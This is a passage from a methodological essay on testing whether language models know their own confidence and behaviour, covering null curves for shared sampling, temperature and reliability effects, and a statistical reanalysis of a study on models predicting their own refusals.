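Verbal confidence and the probability-based measure correlated at between 0.32 and 0.43, depending on the model. In Gemma, where the correlation was 0.37, activations at the last token before the answer predicted 39% of the variance in verbal confidence and 58% of the variance in the probability-based measure. Once the researchers had the activations, knowing one confidence measure added less than 0.3 percentage points to their prediction of the other. So two modestly correlated measures can both be largely contained in a single internal state.

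Being able to predict verbal confidence from an activation doesn't establish that the model uses that activation to produce it. In the earlier experiments on trivia questions, changing the activations just before the answer didn't affect verbal confidence, and those activations predicted it only weakly. The multiple-choice results may differ because the model has already processed every option by that point, whereas in the trivia task there is no answer yet to evaluate. The common source hasn't been established, but it is a serious enough possibility that a low correlation doesn't establish independence.

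A common source is a problem only when the internal signal is something other than the state the study is about. For example, an awkwardly worded question could cause a general hesitancy that both lowers the logit margin and makes the report less reliable.

The fourth phase illustrates how much a shared next-token distribution can matter. GPT-4o's abstention had a correlation of −0.69 with confidence from the first phase, but −0.91 when Kumaran and colleagues took confidence from the same distribution that produced the decision to answer or abstain. They conclude that this later measure already incorporates the instruction about the threshold. Part of the link is also arithmetic, because the probabilities of the five options add up to 1, so the four answers together must lose probability when abstaining gains it.

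In the abstention study, verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the answer's probability did, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that verbal confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer much better than whether the answer was correct. An experimenter who scores verbal confidence against correctness may therefore count a report as wrong even when it accurately describes the model's readiness to commit.

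### The prompt changes the comparison

A model has no single "logit confidence" to compare with its report, because the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang measured the effect of this context in 20 combinations of five open models and four question-answering datasets. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and measured the probability of that answer in different contexts. These included the question alone and the original prompt, which had asked the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct.

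The average score based on the answer's tokens was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt. The order of the answers also changed, which is harder to correct than a change in level alone. The AUROC of the token score rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of the stated confidence necessarily stayed at 0.70. Stated confidence therefore looks better than token probability after the bare question and worse after the original prompt. The better measure switched clearly in 8 of the 20 combinations.

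A prompt can affect how stated confidence compares with the token score even if it never mentions confidence. When Kim and Kang replaced the plain question with an instruction to give only a short guess, the average advantage of stated confidence over the token score fell from 0.15 to −0.02. Adding the request for a probability and the rest of the original prompt's wording lowered it only slightly more, to −0.06. Where the answer began in the conversation made little difference.

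In a test of the margin-for-error prediction, the prompt therefore partly determines which cases count as close to the boundary. If a study finds more errors at small distances under one prompt, the experimenter should check whether the same cases are still close under another. The correlation between logits and reports is also specific to a particular pair of prompts, so the 4.9% from the trivia experiments can't be carried over to a new design.

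The probability can be read under the prompt that produced the answer or after the bare question. The first option describes the situation in which the model chose, but the distance shares that prompt with the report if the model gave its answer and report together. The distance also partly reflects which answer the model chose there. Kim and Kang compared two answers by the same model to the same question, one from the original prompt and one from the short-guess instruction. The answer from the original prompt scored 0.19 higher on average under that prompt, but only 0.01 higher after the bare question. The bare question avoids this advantage and shares less with the report, but the probability may belong to an answer that the model would not have given.

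## Calculating the pattern that sharing produces on its own

When a self-report and the answer used to check it come from the same next-token distribution, the probabilities alone produce some errors near the boundary. For a state with two options, an experimenter can calculate how many before collecting any data. This gives a null curve, the relation between boundary distance and report accuracy expected if the model lacked the kind of self-knowledge being tested.

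### One probability, three curves

Let P(A) = 1/2 + d. A model that picks A with probability 0.6 has d = 0.1, and one that picks it with probability 0.4 has d = −0.1. The boundary is at d = 0, and the boundary distance is |d|, the size of d without its sign. Suppose an experimenter asks the model the same question twice, treats one reply as the reference state and the other as the self-report, and counts how often they match. The match rate depends on the decoding:

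- **Sampled report, greedy answer:** the greedy answer is always the more probable option. A sampled report names that option with probability 1/2 + |d|, so this is how often the two match.
- **Two independent samples:** both replies are A with probability (1/2 + d)² and both are B with probability (1/2 − d)². The terms in d cancel when these are added, which leaves 1/2 + 2d².
- **Greedy report, greedy answer:** both replies are the more probable option, so they always match.

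| Report and answer | Match rate | P(A) = 0.6 | P(A) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled report, greedy answer | 1/2 + \|d\| | 60% | 90% |
| Two independent samples | 1/2 + 2d² | 52% | 82% |
| Greedy report, greedy answer | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The curves also have different shapes. With a sampled report and a greedy answer, accuracy rises by 10 points for every 0.1 of distance, so the plot has a sharp corner at the boundary. With two samples, the curve is almost flat near the boundary and steeper farther away. Accuracy rises by 2 points from d = 0 to d = 0.1 and by 18 points from d = 0.4 to d = 0.5.

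If the report is greedy and the answer is sampled, the match rate is again 1/2 + |d|, but here that is the highest rate that complete knowledge of the distribution allows. Even exact knowledge of P(A) doesn't determine how a fresh random draw will turn out, so the best strategy is to report the more probable option. At P(A) = 0.6, this strategy scores 60%, while reporting another random draw scores 52%. The gap is widest at P(A) = 0.75, where the scores are 75% and 62.5%, and it disappears at the boundary. Both strategies produce more errors near the boundary, so the experimenter has to tell them apart at intermediate distances. Even at the best distance, they need about 110 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

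*Strangers to Themselves* makes an allowance of this kind. For each model and type of behaviour, the researchers simulated the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measured rates. They dropped combinations whose rates were too noisy or varied too little to rank. When models saw the exact test questions, the median correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was only 0.27 of this maximum, so noise in the measured rates doesn't explain why the predictions were weak.

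Experimenters usually group cases into bins by distance, and the match rate at a bin's average distance can differ from the bin's average match rate. Suppose half the cases in a bin have d = 0 and the other half have d = 0.4. Two independent samples will match in 50% of the first half and 82% of the second, or 66% overall. But the average distance is 0.2, where the curve gives 58%. An experimenter who uses that value as the null will mistake the 8-point difference for self-knowledge. Calculating the match rate for each case and then averaging avoids this error.

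Research on human confidence faces a similar problem. As evidence gets stronger, people tend to become more confident in their correct decisions but less confident in their mistakes, which looks as if they can sense their own errors. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) reproduced this pattern by simulating a decision-maker with a single internal number, whose sign determines the choice and whose size determines the confidence. When a stimulus is clearly moving left, noise rarely pushes the number far to the right, so the few wrong answers come with low confidence.

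The single-number model can be tested because its confidence in its own choice never falls below 50%. Evidence favouring the other option would have changed the choice. A person who answers and immediately thinks "that was wrong" must be using more than that one number. This test doesn't work for a language model that samples its answers. If P(A) is 0.9 and the model samples B, the same distribution gives B a confidence of 0.1, so the model appears to have caught its own error.

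### The temperature sets the width of the margin

Plotting accuracy against the logit margin m brings in the temperature T. By the softmax formula, a sampled report matches the greedy answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)). For this to be 0.9, e^(−m/T) must equal 1/9, so

m = T ln 9 ≈ 2.2T.

Suppose a researcher defines a model's margin for error as the range in which its reports are less than 90% accurate. That range extends to a logit margin of 1.1 at temperature 0.5, 2.2 at temperature 1, and 4.4 at temperature 2. If the researcher also samples the answer, the limit rises to about 2.9 times the temperature. The logits are the same throughout, so the differences in width come from the researcher's settings. Two models with identical logits would seem to differ in self-knowledge if one ran at temperature 0.7 and the other at 1.

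Measuring distance as a probability at the same temperature hides this effect but doesn't remove it. The curve is then 1/2 + |d| at every temperature, but changing the temperature moves the cases along it. For example, a pair of options with a logit margin of 2.2 has P(A) = 0.9 at temperature 1 and 0.75 at temperature 2.

Temperature affects measured performance in real experiments too. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran three models on trivia questions at seven temperatures and predicted that temperature would not change how well the probability of an answer separates right answers from wrong ones. But the AUROC rose by between 0.07 and 0.15 from the lowest temperature to the highest, while accuracy fell. One model went from 59.2% correct to 33.6%. Cacioli attributes the higher AUROC to a wider spread of probability scores at high temperatures, not to better knowledge. (The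 automatic scoring was rough, with a missed-match rate of 30.1% in a human check, meaning correct answers that it marked wrong.)

With greedy decoding the formula gives a margin of zero, but rounding leaves a very narrow one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a small model's greedy choices at 32,640 positions when it processed texts one at a time and 32 at a time. The choice changed at 62 positions, all of them among the 1,405 where the top two logits differed by less than 0.05. Greedy choices therefore matched at 95.6% of those 1,405 positions and at all the others. Repeating the run with each text alone changed none of the choices.

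The number format affects this margin much as temperature affects the other one. In a separate comparison over the same number of positions, the choice changed 320 times in the coarser of two 16-bit formats, 45 times in the finer one, and never in a 32-bit format. These errors are negligible for a one-word report but add up in longer outputs. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that the batch altered 0.3% to 1.3% of greedy choices across five models, usually where another token was nearly tied for first place. Before Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained their model to widen its margins, 53.8% of its written solutions to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. A report that follows pages of reasoning can therefore change between greedy runs, although a different token in the reasoning need not change the conclusion.

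### When the report helps choose the right answer

The curve is different when the report is one of the answers in the majority vote that determines the reference state. Suppose the vote has three answers.

When P(A) = 1/2, all three answers agree a quarter of the time, and the report then always matches the majority. Otherwise they split two to one, and the report matches with probability 2/3. The total probability of a match is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 75%. A fourth answer not counted in the vote would match the majority only 50% of the time.

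| P(A) | One of the three answers | A separate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 76% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 88% |

(The formulas are 3/4 + d² for an answer that took part in the vote and 1/2 + 3d² − 4d⁴ for a separate one.)

Here sharing hides errors near the boundary. It adds 25 points to accuracy at P(A) = 0.5 but only 3 at 0.9, so a model with no self-knowledge looks fairly reliable even when both answers are equally likely. Taking more samples reduces this effect slowly. At P(A) = 0.5, one answer from a set of five matches that set's majority 69% of the time. The rate falls to 62% for a set of 11 and is still 54% for a set of 101.

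The same inflation affects measures of a model's consistency. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) scores each harmful request by the share of the model's responses that have the most common label. This share is the chance that a randomly chosen response matches the most common label, when that response was itself counted in finding the label. With five responses and two labels, the score can't fall below 0.6, and a model that chose the label for each response by tossing a coin would average 0.69.

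### Predicting refusals

These calculations matter for a study that looks like a direct test of the margin-for-error prediction. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse potentially harmful requests. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B. The 300 requests covered ten topics, such as weapons and fraud, and each had three variants, the original and two paraphrases.

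A model first received a variant and predicted whether it would refuse, with a confidence from 1 to 5. In a fresh conversation, it received the same variant as an ordinary request. An automatic classifier sorted each response into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and Gondil counted full and partial refusals as refusals.

Gondil measured the predictions with signal detection theory, a method from psychology for separating how well someone tells two situations apart from how much they lean towards one answer. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, recommend measures of this type because simple correlations between confidence and accuracy are susceptible to such leanings. In Gondil's study the hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of compliant responses for which it had wrongly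 predicted a refusal. The sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A model that predicts 90% of its refusals and gives 10% false alarms has a d′ of 2.56. If its predictions are unrelated to its behaviour, d′ is 0.

Overall d′ was high for all four models: 3.51 for Sonnet 4, 3.29 for Llama, 3.25 for Sonnet 4.5 and 2.40 for GPT-5.2. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy, 95.7%. Llama had the lowest, 80.0%, despite its high d′, because it predicted refusal far too often.

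Gondil then sorted the requests by how often the model had actually refused their variants. Sensitivity fell to between 0.5 and 2.1 for requests in the middle, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 for clear cases, and accuracy fell too. The margin-for-error argument predicts this pattern. But the same refusals both put a request in the middle and determine whether the predictions about it were right.

### What three variants can show

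The following reanalysis, which is not Gondil's, uses the published accuracies and assumes that every request had exactly three variants, so a model could refuse zero to three of them. The table compares each model's accuracy with the best score a model could get by making the same prediction for all three variants.

| Variants refused | Best constant prediction | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 405B |
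|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 ("safe") | 100% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 1 of 3 ("leaning safe") | 66.7% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 2 of 3 ("leaning harmful") | 66.7% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 3 of 3 ("harmful") | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

If a model refuses one of a request's three variants and answers the other two, always predicting "I will comply" is right for two variants, and always predicting "I will refuse" is right for one. A constant prediction therefore can't score above 66.7% on such a request, however well the model knows its own tendencies. The observed scores in the two middle rows range from 55.6% to 78.8%, so some fall below this limit and some exceed it.

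The drop can appear even when all requests are equally close to the boundary. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of refusing any variant of any request. It will refuse none of the three variants for about 51% of requests and one variant for about 38%. If it correctly predicts that it will usually comply, it scores 100% on the requests in the "safe" row and 66.7% on those in the "leaning safe" row, although the two sets differ only by chance.

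Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 score above the cap in both middle rows, and GPT-5.2 does so in one. To exceed the cap, a model's predictions must vary across variants of the same request and match its behaviour more often than constant predictions would. Random variation in the predictions would normally lower the score. For a request refused once in three, a model that predicts refusal with probability q, regardless of the variant, is right with probability 2/3 − q/3. At q = 1/3 that is 55.6%, which is also Llama's score in the "leaning safe" row. Llama's score alone doesn't show that its predictions were random, because a model that can partly foresee which variant it will refuse, but predicts refusal too often, can get the same score.

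The scores above the cap may be evidence of self-knowledge, since a model may be able to anticipate that one wording will trigger a refusal and another won't. But one paraphrase may also sound more dangerous than the others, in which case an outsider who read the three variants could make the same prediction. Chance could also contribute, because the Claude models had only 32 to 38 requests in the middle categories. And the cap can be higher for a request with extra variants. If a model refuses one variant out of four, for example, a constant prediction is right 75% of the time.

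Sonnet 4.5 is less accurate than the best constant prediction on clear requests and more accurate than it on requests in the middle. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in the raw accuracies.

The d′ figures for the categories have a more serious problem. If a model refused none of the variants in the "safe" row, there are no refusals to calculate a hit rate from. Gondil uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of refusals. This turns 0 out of 0 into a hit rate of 0.5, and z(0.5) is 0, so the d′ for this row is just −z of the false-alarm rate. GPT-5.2 was wrong about 3.6% of these variants, and −z(0.036) is 1.80, very close to the 1.78 that Gondil reports.

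A model that made the same prediction for every variant of a request would have a d′ of 0 in the "leaning safe" row, because every request contributes one refusal and two compliant responses, which makes the hit and false-alarm rates equal. GPT-5.2's d′ in this row was 0.51. With an accuracy of 66.0%, this means that it predicted refusal for roughly 35% of the variants it refused and 18% of those it answered. GPT-5.2 therefore has some ability to tell variants of the same request apart, even though its accuracy is slightly below the cap for constant predictions. Gondil describes the 0.51 as a 71% drop from 1.78, but the 1.78 is not evidence about whether GPT-5.2 can foresee its refusals, so comparing the two numbers can't measure a loss of sensitivity at the boundary.

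The overall d′ values don't have this problem, because they combine requests that the models refused with requests they answered. These values show that the models can predict most of their refusals, although another reader who recognises obviously harmful requests might predict them too.

### The nearly empty middle

Gondil counted at most one request per model that the model refused between 40% and 60% of the time, and concluded that models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. With three variants, however, the only possible refusal rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so no request can fall in that band. Even a request that a model refused exactly half the time would land in the "leaning" categories with probability 3/4 and in the clear ones with probability 1/4.

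Gondil's one exception is a question about explosives on which Sonnet 4.5's predictions were 50% accurate. An accuracy of 50% is also impossible with three variants, so this question must have had a different number of datapoints.

The number of variants isn't fully clear from the published totals. Three variants of 300 requests for four models would give 3,600 datapoints, but Gondil reports 3,754. According to the paper's appendix, Llama had additional variants, with 1,070 datapoints against 900 for each of the other models. These figures add up to 3,770, which is 16 more than the reported total. If the total of 3,754 is correct, Llama had 1,054. Either way, the cap of 66.7% is less certain to hold for Llama than for the others.

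Intermediate behaviour appears when researchers collect more responses. Larsen gave four smaller models 876 harmful requests and collected 20 responses to each, five at each of four temperatures. For 7.9% of the prompts, the most common label covered only 40% to 60% of the responses. When asked for a copyrighted passage, for example, one model refused ten times, gave a partial answer seven times and complied three times.

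Some of this variation comes from pooling temperatures. When all five responses to a request were generated at the same temperature, Llama 3.1 8B's label changed at least once on 5.1% of requests with greedy decoding and 23.6% at temperature 1. Larsen also found that some label changes came from the judging model rather than the responses. An experimenter who sorts requests by refusal rate is therefore partly sorting them by temperature and by the judging model's mistakes.

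Accuracy also depends on how refusal is defined. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy for the Claude and GPT models changed by 15 to 32 points, and Llama, which had been the least accurate model, moved well ahead of GPT-5.2 (79.7% against 56.8%).

### Harm levels and confidence

The requests in Gondil's study can also be grouped by harm level, which doesn't depend on what the models did. The levels ran from 1 to 5, and level 3 was meant to be the borderline. But errors peaked at level 4, "likely harmful". Sonnet 4 was wrong on 20.7% of the level 4 variants and 9.0% of those at level 3.

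According to Gondil, the refusal rate was only 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4, so the models' actual boundary was closer to level 4. The peak at level 4 is better evidence of difficulty near a boundary than the results by refusal rate, because chance refusals can't move a request from one level to another. It is still weak evidence, because a level with a 57% refusal rate could consist of requests a model always refuses and others it always answers, with hardly any close cases.

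Of Sonnet 4's 63 errors in the whole study, 60 were predictions of refusals that didn't happen, so nearly all its level 3 errors must be of this kind. Models almost always answer level 3 requests, so random variation in the behaviour can't explain many of these errors. Sonnet 4's predictions seem to have put its own boundary in the wrong place.

Gondil recognises part of the problem with the middle categories, describing the fall in sensitivity there as "not a failure of introspection per se". Gondil attributes it to real uncertainty in the models' decisions, since variable behaviour is harder to predict. The calculation above supports this for constant predictions, but it also shows that the d′ comparison can't measure the size of the effect.

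A model whose behaviour varies will get some yes-or-no predictions wrong, but it can still show its uncertainty by predicting compliance with a low confidence rating. Sonnet 4.5 did something like this. It was right in 98.3% of its top-confidence predictions, and the published totals imply about 80% for the rest. GPT-5.2 gave the top rating to 87% of its predictions and was right in 89.8% of them, barely above its overall 88.9%. Its confidence was therefore almost no help in identifying its errors, and the cap on the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions doesn't explain that.

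### A ratio calculated from one table

The statistic a researcher uses to summarise the results can also introduce overlap. Research on humans often uses meta-d′ to measure how well people judge their own decisions. A person chooses between two alternatives, such as whether or not a faint tone was present, and rates their confidence in each decision. Ordinary d′ measures how well they do the task. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed relation between confidence and correctness.

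The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that a value of 1 means the confidence judgement uses all the available information, and a lower value means it uses only a fraction. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025) compared the M-ratio with the alternatives and found none that was clearly better.

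*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) originally used the M-ratio to compare four language models across 224,000 answers to factual questions. It measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The questions were open-ended and offered no choice between two alternatives from which to calculate d′, so the analysis treated "correct" and "incorrect" as the alternatives. Both d′ and meta-d′ then came from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio, the M-ratio, was close to 1 by construction.

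In July 2026 Cacioli withdrew the measure. Its formula assumes that confidence varies equally among right and wrong answers, and the differences between models had come from violations of that assumption. Ranking the models by how unequal the variation was gave almost the same order as ranking them by M-ratio (a rank correlation of 0.95).

By then, *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) had relied on the ratio to choose a subject for training. Cacioli took science, which had the lowest M-ratio, and trained a model to improve its confidence there. The training failed on all four preregistered hypotheses. When Cacioli ran the same model on the same 3,000 questions in two number formats, the M-ratio rankings of four subjects were uncorrelated between formats, and arts and literature moved from last place to first. The AUROC rankings were identical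 in both formats.

The M-ratios in that comparison ranged from 0.47 to 1.54. A value close to 1 is expected in the ideal case, but real data can differ greatly from it, especially when d′ is small. Some of the d′ values were below 0.5, where Cacioli warns that the ratio becomes unstable. A ratio built from overlapping quantities can therefore vary widely without measuring what its name suggests.

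The replacement is normalised metacognitive information, or meta-I₂ᵣ:

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H(correct) is the entropy of correctness, or how uncertain someone is about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence. I(correct; confidence) is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. Suppose a model is right half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit, and it expresses high and low confidence equally often. If 80% of its high-confidence answers and 20% of its low-confidence answers are right, the measure is 0.28. It would be 0 if confidence were unrelated to correctness and 1 if confidence always showed whether the answer was right. The calculation doesn't require a two-alternative task or a d′.

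Changing the measure reversed the ranking of the models. The revised paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, with a perfect inverse ranking on two sets of questions. A second correction, to the program that marked the answers, removed most of that result. The program tended to reject correct answers from the most verbose model. This affected both quantities in the comparison, because correctness determines a model's accuracy and is also one of the two inputs to meta-I₂ᵣ. With better marking, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness was −0.80 on one set of questions and 0.00 on the other. In a further check, 18.4% of the answers that the improved program still rejected were correct.

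Cacioli also tests each result against a permutation null, shuffling the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times and recalculating the measure each time. This corrects for the tendency of small samples to make confidence look informative. But it would not correct for the circularity in the test based on P(yes). Shuffling the reports among the cases removes every link between report and distance, including the arithmetic one, so the shuffled data show no trend. The real data would rise with distance and easily pass the test, even if each report were a weighted coin toss.

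A null for that test has to preserve the overlap. The experimenter can simulate a model that draws its reports and answers from the same probabilities, then sort, exclude and score the simulated data in the same way as the real data. For a study like Gondil's, the experimenter would give each simulated request a refusal probability, draw three responses and three predictions from it, and sort the requests by the simulated refusals. Any drop in accuracy towards the middle categories in the simulated data comes from the design alone.

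## Detecting and reducing noise that the measures share

Simulating the overlap works when the experimenter knows exactly what the two measurements have in common, but often they don't. A boundary distance and a self-report may each contain separate noise as well as noise they share because they came from the same run, in unknown proportions. The experimenter can still calculate how a given amount of shared noise would affect the results, and estimate the actual amount by repeating the measurements in separate runs.

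### How shared errors add to a correlation

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, treat a measurement as a target value plus an error. The target value is the average that a researcher would get by repeating the measurement on the same case many times, and the error is how far a single measurement falls from that average. The reliability of a measurement, ρ, is the share of its variance across cases that comes from the target values. If the errors are unrelated to the target values, the correlation between two measurements X and Y is

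r_observed = r_true √(ρ_X ρ_Y) + r_error √((1 − ρ_X)(1 − ρ_Y)),

where r_true is the correlation between the target values and r_error is the correlation between the errors.

Suppose two states are unrelated (r_true = 0), error makes up 30% of the variance in each measurement, and the errors correlate at 0.5. The observed correlation is then 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. With about 350 cases, this correlation would have an 80% chance of being statistically significant.

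If the target values really do correlate at 0.5, noise shrinks their contribution to 0.35 and the shared error adds 0.15. The observed correlation is then 0.50, which matches the true value only by luck. If the errors were correlated equally strongly but negatively, the observed correlation would be 0.20.

These sizes apply to continuous measurements, such as a confidence rating. The sizes are different when the experimenter scores reports only as right or wrong, but shared error can still create or hide a relation in the same way.

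### A probe before and after the question

*Don't Ask* shows how hard it can be to tell shared error from a real relation. In its experiments, eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. The researchers built probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. A probe is a direction in the model's activations that separates responses written under opposite instructions, such as instructions to be happy or to be sad. The probe score is how far an activation lies along that direction.

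After each response, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to rate one of the states from 0 to 9. The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. They took the probe score twice, once as an average over the response before the question and once at the token where the model begins its answer. The logits at that token also produce the rating.

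Before the question, the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 13.6% at the answer token. These averages cover only the combinations of model and state with a significant positive association, which were 13 of the 32 before the question and 19 after it. Selecting for significance inflates the averages, which were 1.0% and 8.4% over all 32 combinations.

The increase has at least two possible explanations. The probe score and the rating both depend on the activation at one token, so anything unusual about that activation affects both. The researchers acknowledge that the probe might even pick up the number the model is about to give. Alternatively, the question may create a new state, which the rating then reflects.

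The researchers also took the probe score at the token where the model starts its reply to the user's real next message, instead of to the rating question. That score explained only 0.5% of the variance across all 32 combinations. The score at the token that starts the response before the rating question was also only weakly associated with the rating. The increase therefore doesn't come from using a single token or the start of a reply.

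In another control, the researchers asked how long the model's last response was. This question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, about as much as the questions about the four states did. But the score after the length question hardly predicted the model's rating of its state, so disturbing the activations is not enough by itself to produce the association. This control rules out neither explanation, because the length question differs from the state questions in both topic and computation.

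Steering gives some evidence about whether the probe's direction affects the ratings. In LLaMA 3B, adding the direction before the question barely changed the ratings for three of the four states, although it moved the probe score over the preceding response by at least nine times its normal spread. Adding the direction from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the effect of adding it throughout. So activations along this direction influence the rating once the model has received the question. Steering can't establish whether the direction represents a feeling or just a higher number.

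If the question made the model happier and the model reported that happiness, the wellbeing rating should follow the wellbeing probe more closely than the other three probes. But a rating had its strongest association with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In LLaMA 8B, the association of the wellbeing rating was 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. This is evidence against the simplest version of the new-state explanation, but it doesn't establish that the association is an artefact. As a further control, the experimenter could mention happiness in a question that asks for an unrelated number. The probe score should still shift if the topic creates a state, but not if the shift is only a trace of the wellbeing rating.

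Under either explanation, the answer token is a bad place to measure boundary distance when testing the margin-for-error prediction. The distance would partly contain the report, or it would describe a state that exists only because of the question.

Measuring distance before the question avoids the shared activation, but it might show no link between distance and errors because the question then changes the state. Probe scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.12 between the start of an ordinary reply and the start of the answer to a rating question. *Don't Ask* contains some evidence that the change is only partial, since the rating's correlation with the probe at the answer token rose from 0.14 in the first turn to 0.30 in the last four. If the question had replaced the state entirely, the length of the conversation shouldn't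 have mattered.

### Taking the measurements from separate runs

When two measurements come from separate runs, their run-specific errors are independent, so the shared-error part of the formula is zero. The gap between the same-run and separate-run correlations therefore estimates how much shared error contributed to the same-run correlation, provided the two versions are identical in every other respect. In the trivia experiments on verbal confidence described earlier, the separate run also used a different prompt, so the gap doesn't isolate shared error.

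Li and Ni applied the method to image classifiers. They trained the same network several times with different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) and computed two difficulty scores for each of 50,000 training images. One score is the size of the network's error early in training, and the other is how much its probability for the right label fluctuates during training. When both scores came from the same training run, their errors correlated at +0.28. The scores had reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.84, so by the formula the shared error adds about 0.07 to the correlation between the scores. Li and Ni avoided this by taking the two scores from runs with different seeds, which gave a correlation of 0.64.

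An experimenter who tests a finished language model usually can't retrain it but can vary the prompt. Li and Ni also gave 15 small language models 2,365 multiple-choice science questions in 32 versions, which differed in the wording of the instructions, the order of the options and whether the prompt contained solved examples. They always took the option with the highest logit, so there was no random sampling. A single version was still a poor measure of how hard a question was for a model, with a reliability of at most 0.65. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the reliability was 0.36 for one version and 0.95 for the average of all 32.

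A hundred samples from one prompt all share the error from that prompt's wording and option order. Splitting the samples into two sets separates the random draws but leaves this error in both. To separate it too, the experimenter has to measure boundary distance with some wordings and option orders and score the self-reports with others.

### Why dividing by the reliability can fail

Separate runs remove shared error, but each measurement's own noise still shrinks the correlation. The traditional correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides the observed correlation by √(ρ_X ρ_Y), where ρ_X and ρ_Y are the reliabilities of the two measures, but the experimenter has only estimates of these.

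A common estimate of reliability compares how much repeated measurements of one case disagree with how much different cases differ. The estimate is close to zero when the repeats happen to disagree almost as much as the cases do, and negative when they disagree more. If the observed correlation is 0.3 and the estimated reliabilities are 0.05 and 0.4, the corrected correlation is 2.1, which is impossible. When Li and Ni applied the correction within each of the 100 image categories in their data, using two seeds, it gave values above 1 or below −1 in 70 of them, the largest being about 24,000.

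Estimating the reliabilities from different seeds than the correlation doesn't solve the problem. A reliability estimate can still be just above zero, and dividing by a number near zero can give an arbitrarily large result. Li and Ni prove that, under fairly general conditions, the expected squared error of the correction is infinite even with separate seeds.

They recommend correcting the correlation only if both reliabilities pass a significance test, and dividing by the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval, which makes the correction smaller and safer. In simulations with 50 cases, three repeats and a reliability of 0.2 for the averaged repeats, at least one measure failed the test 87% of the time, so the procedure returned the uncorrected correlation. With 500 cases, the procedure cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. Most studies with a few dozen noisy cases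 should therefore report the uncorrected value.

Correcting a same-run correlation for unreliability increases the effect of shared error. In one of Li and Ni's simulations, each score was an average over two seeds with a reliability of 2/3, and the errors correlated at 0.3. By the formula, the shared error adds 0.10 to the observed correlation. Dividing by the reliability raises that to 0.15, which matches the inflation they found. The experimenter should therefore separate the runs before considering any correction.

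### When the marking shares the error

Marking can also introduce shared error if whatever makes a case look close to the boundary also makes the marker more likely to reject a correct answer. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) analysed this problem in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* for uncertainty scores, which researchers usually judge by AUROC.

If the marking errors are independent of the uncertainty score, they pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Let *p* be the share of answers marked "correct" that really are correct, and *q* the share marked "wrong" that really are wrong. Their result then simplifies to

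measured AUROC = 0.5 + (p + q − 1)(true AUROC − 0.5).

With *p* and *q* both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. The marking shrinks all scores in the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same on average.

Correlated errors are more harmful because they can make a useless score look informative. Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, half of each kind are correct, and the uncertainty score labels every long answer uncertain and every short answer certain. Its true AUROC is 0.5. If the marking program wrongly rejects 40% of the correct long answers, the measured AUROC rises to 0.60. If it made those mistakes on the short answers instead, the measured AUROC would fall to 0.40.

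Santilli and colleagues found that answer length has this effect in practice. The probability of a whole answer falls with every added token, so a score based on it treats long answers as uncertain. Several common marking methods compare the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer, and some of them penalise long answers. Under these methods, answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty scores. When another language model marked the answers, length ranked last.

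If an experimenter measures boundary distance by the probability of a full sentence and marks answers by word overlap, "close" cases would therefore show more errors, partly because both measures depend on length. Using a language model as the judge reduces this problem, and such judges agreed with human annotators better than the other methods did on 450 answers. But Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model also supplies the uncertainty score, its mistakes as a judge are likely to correlate with that score.

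### Choosing close cases with a noisy measure

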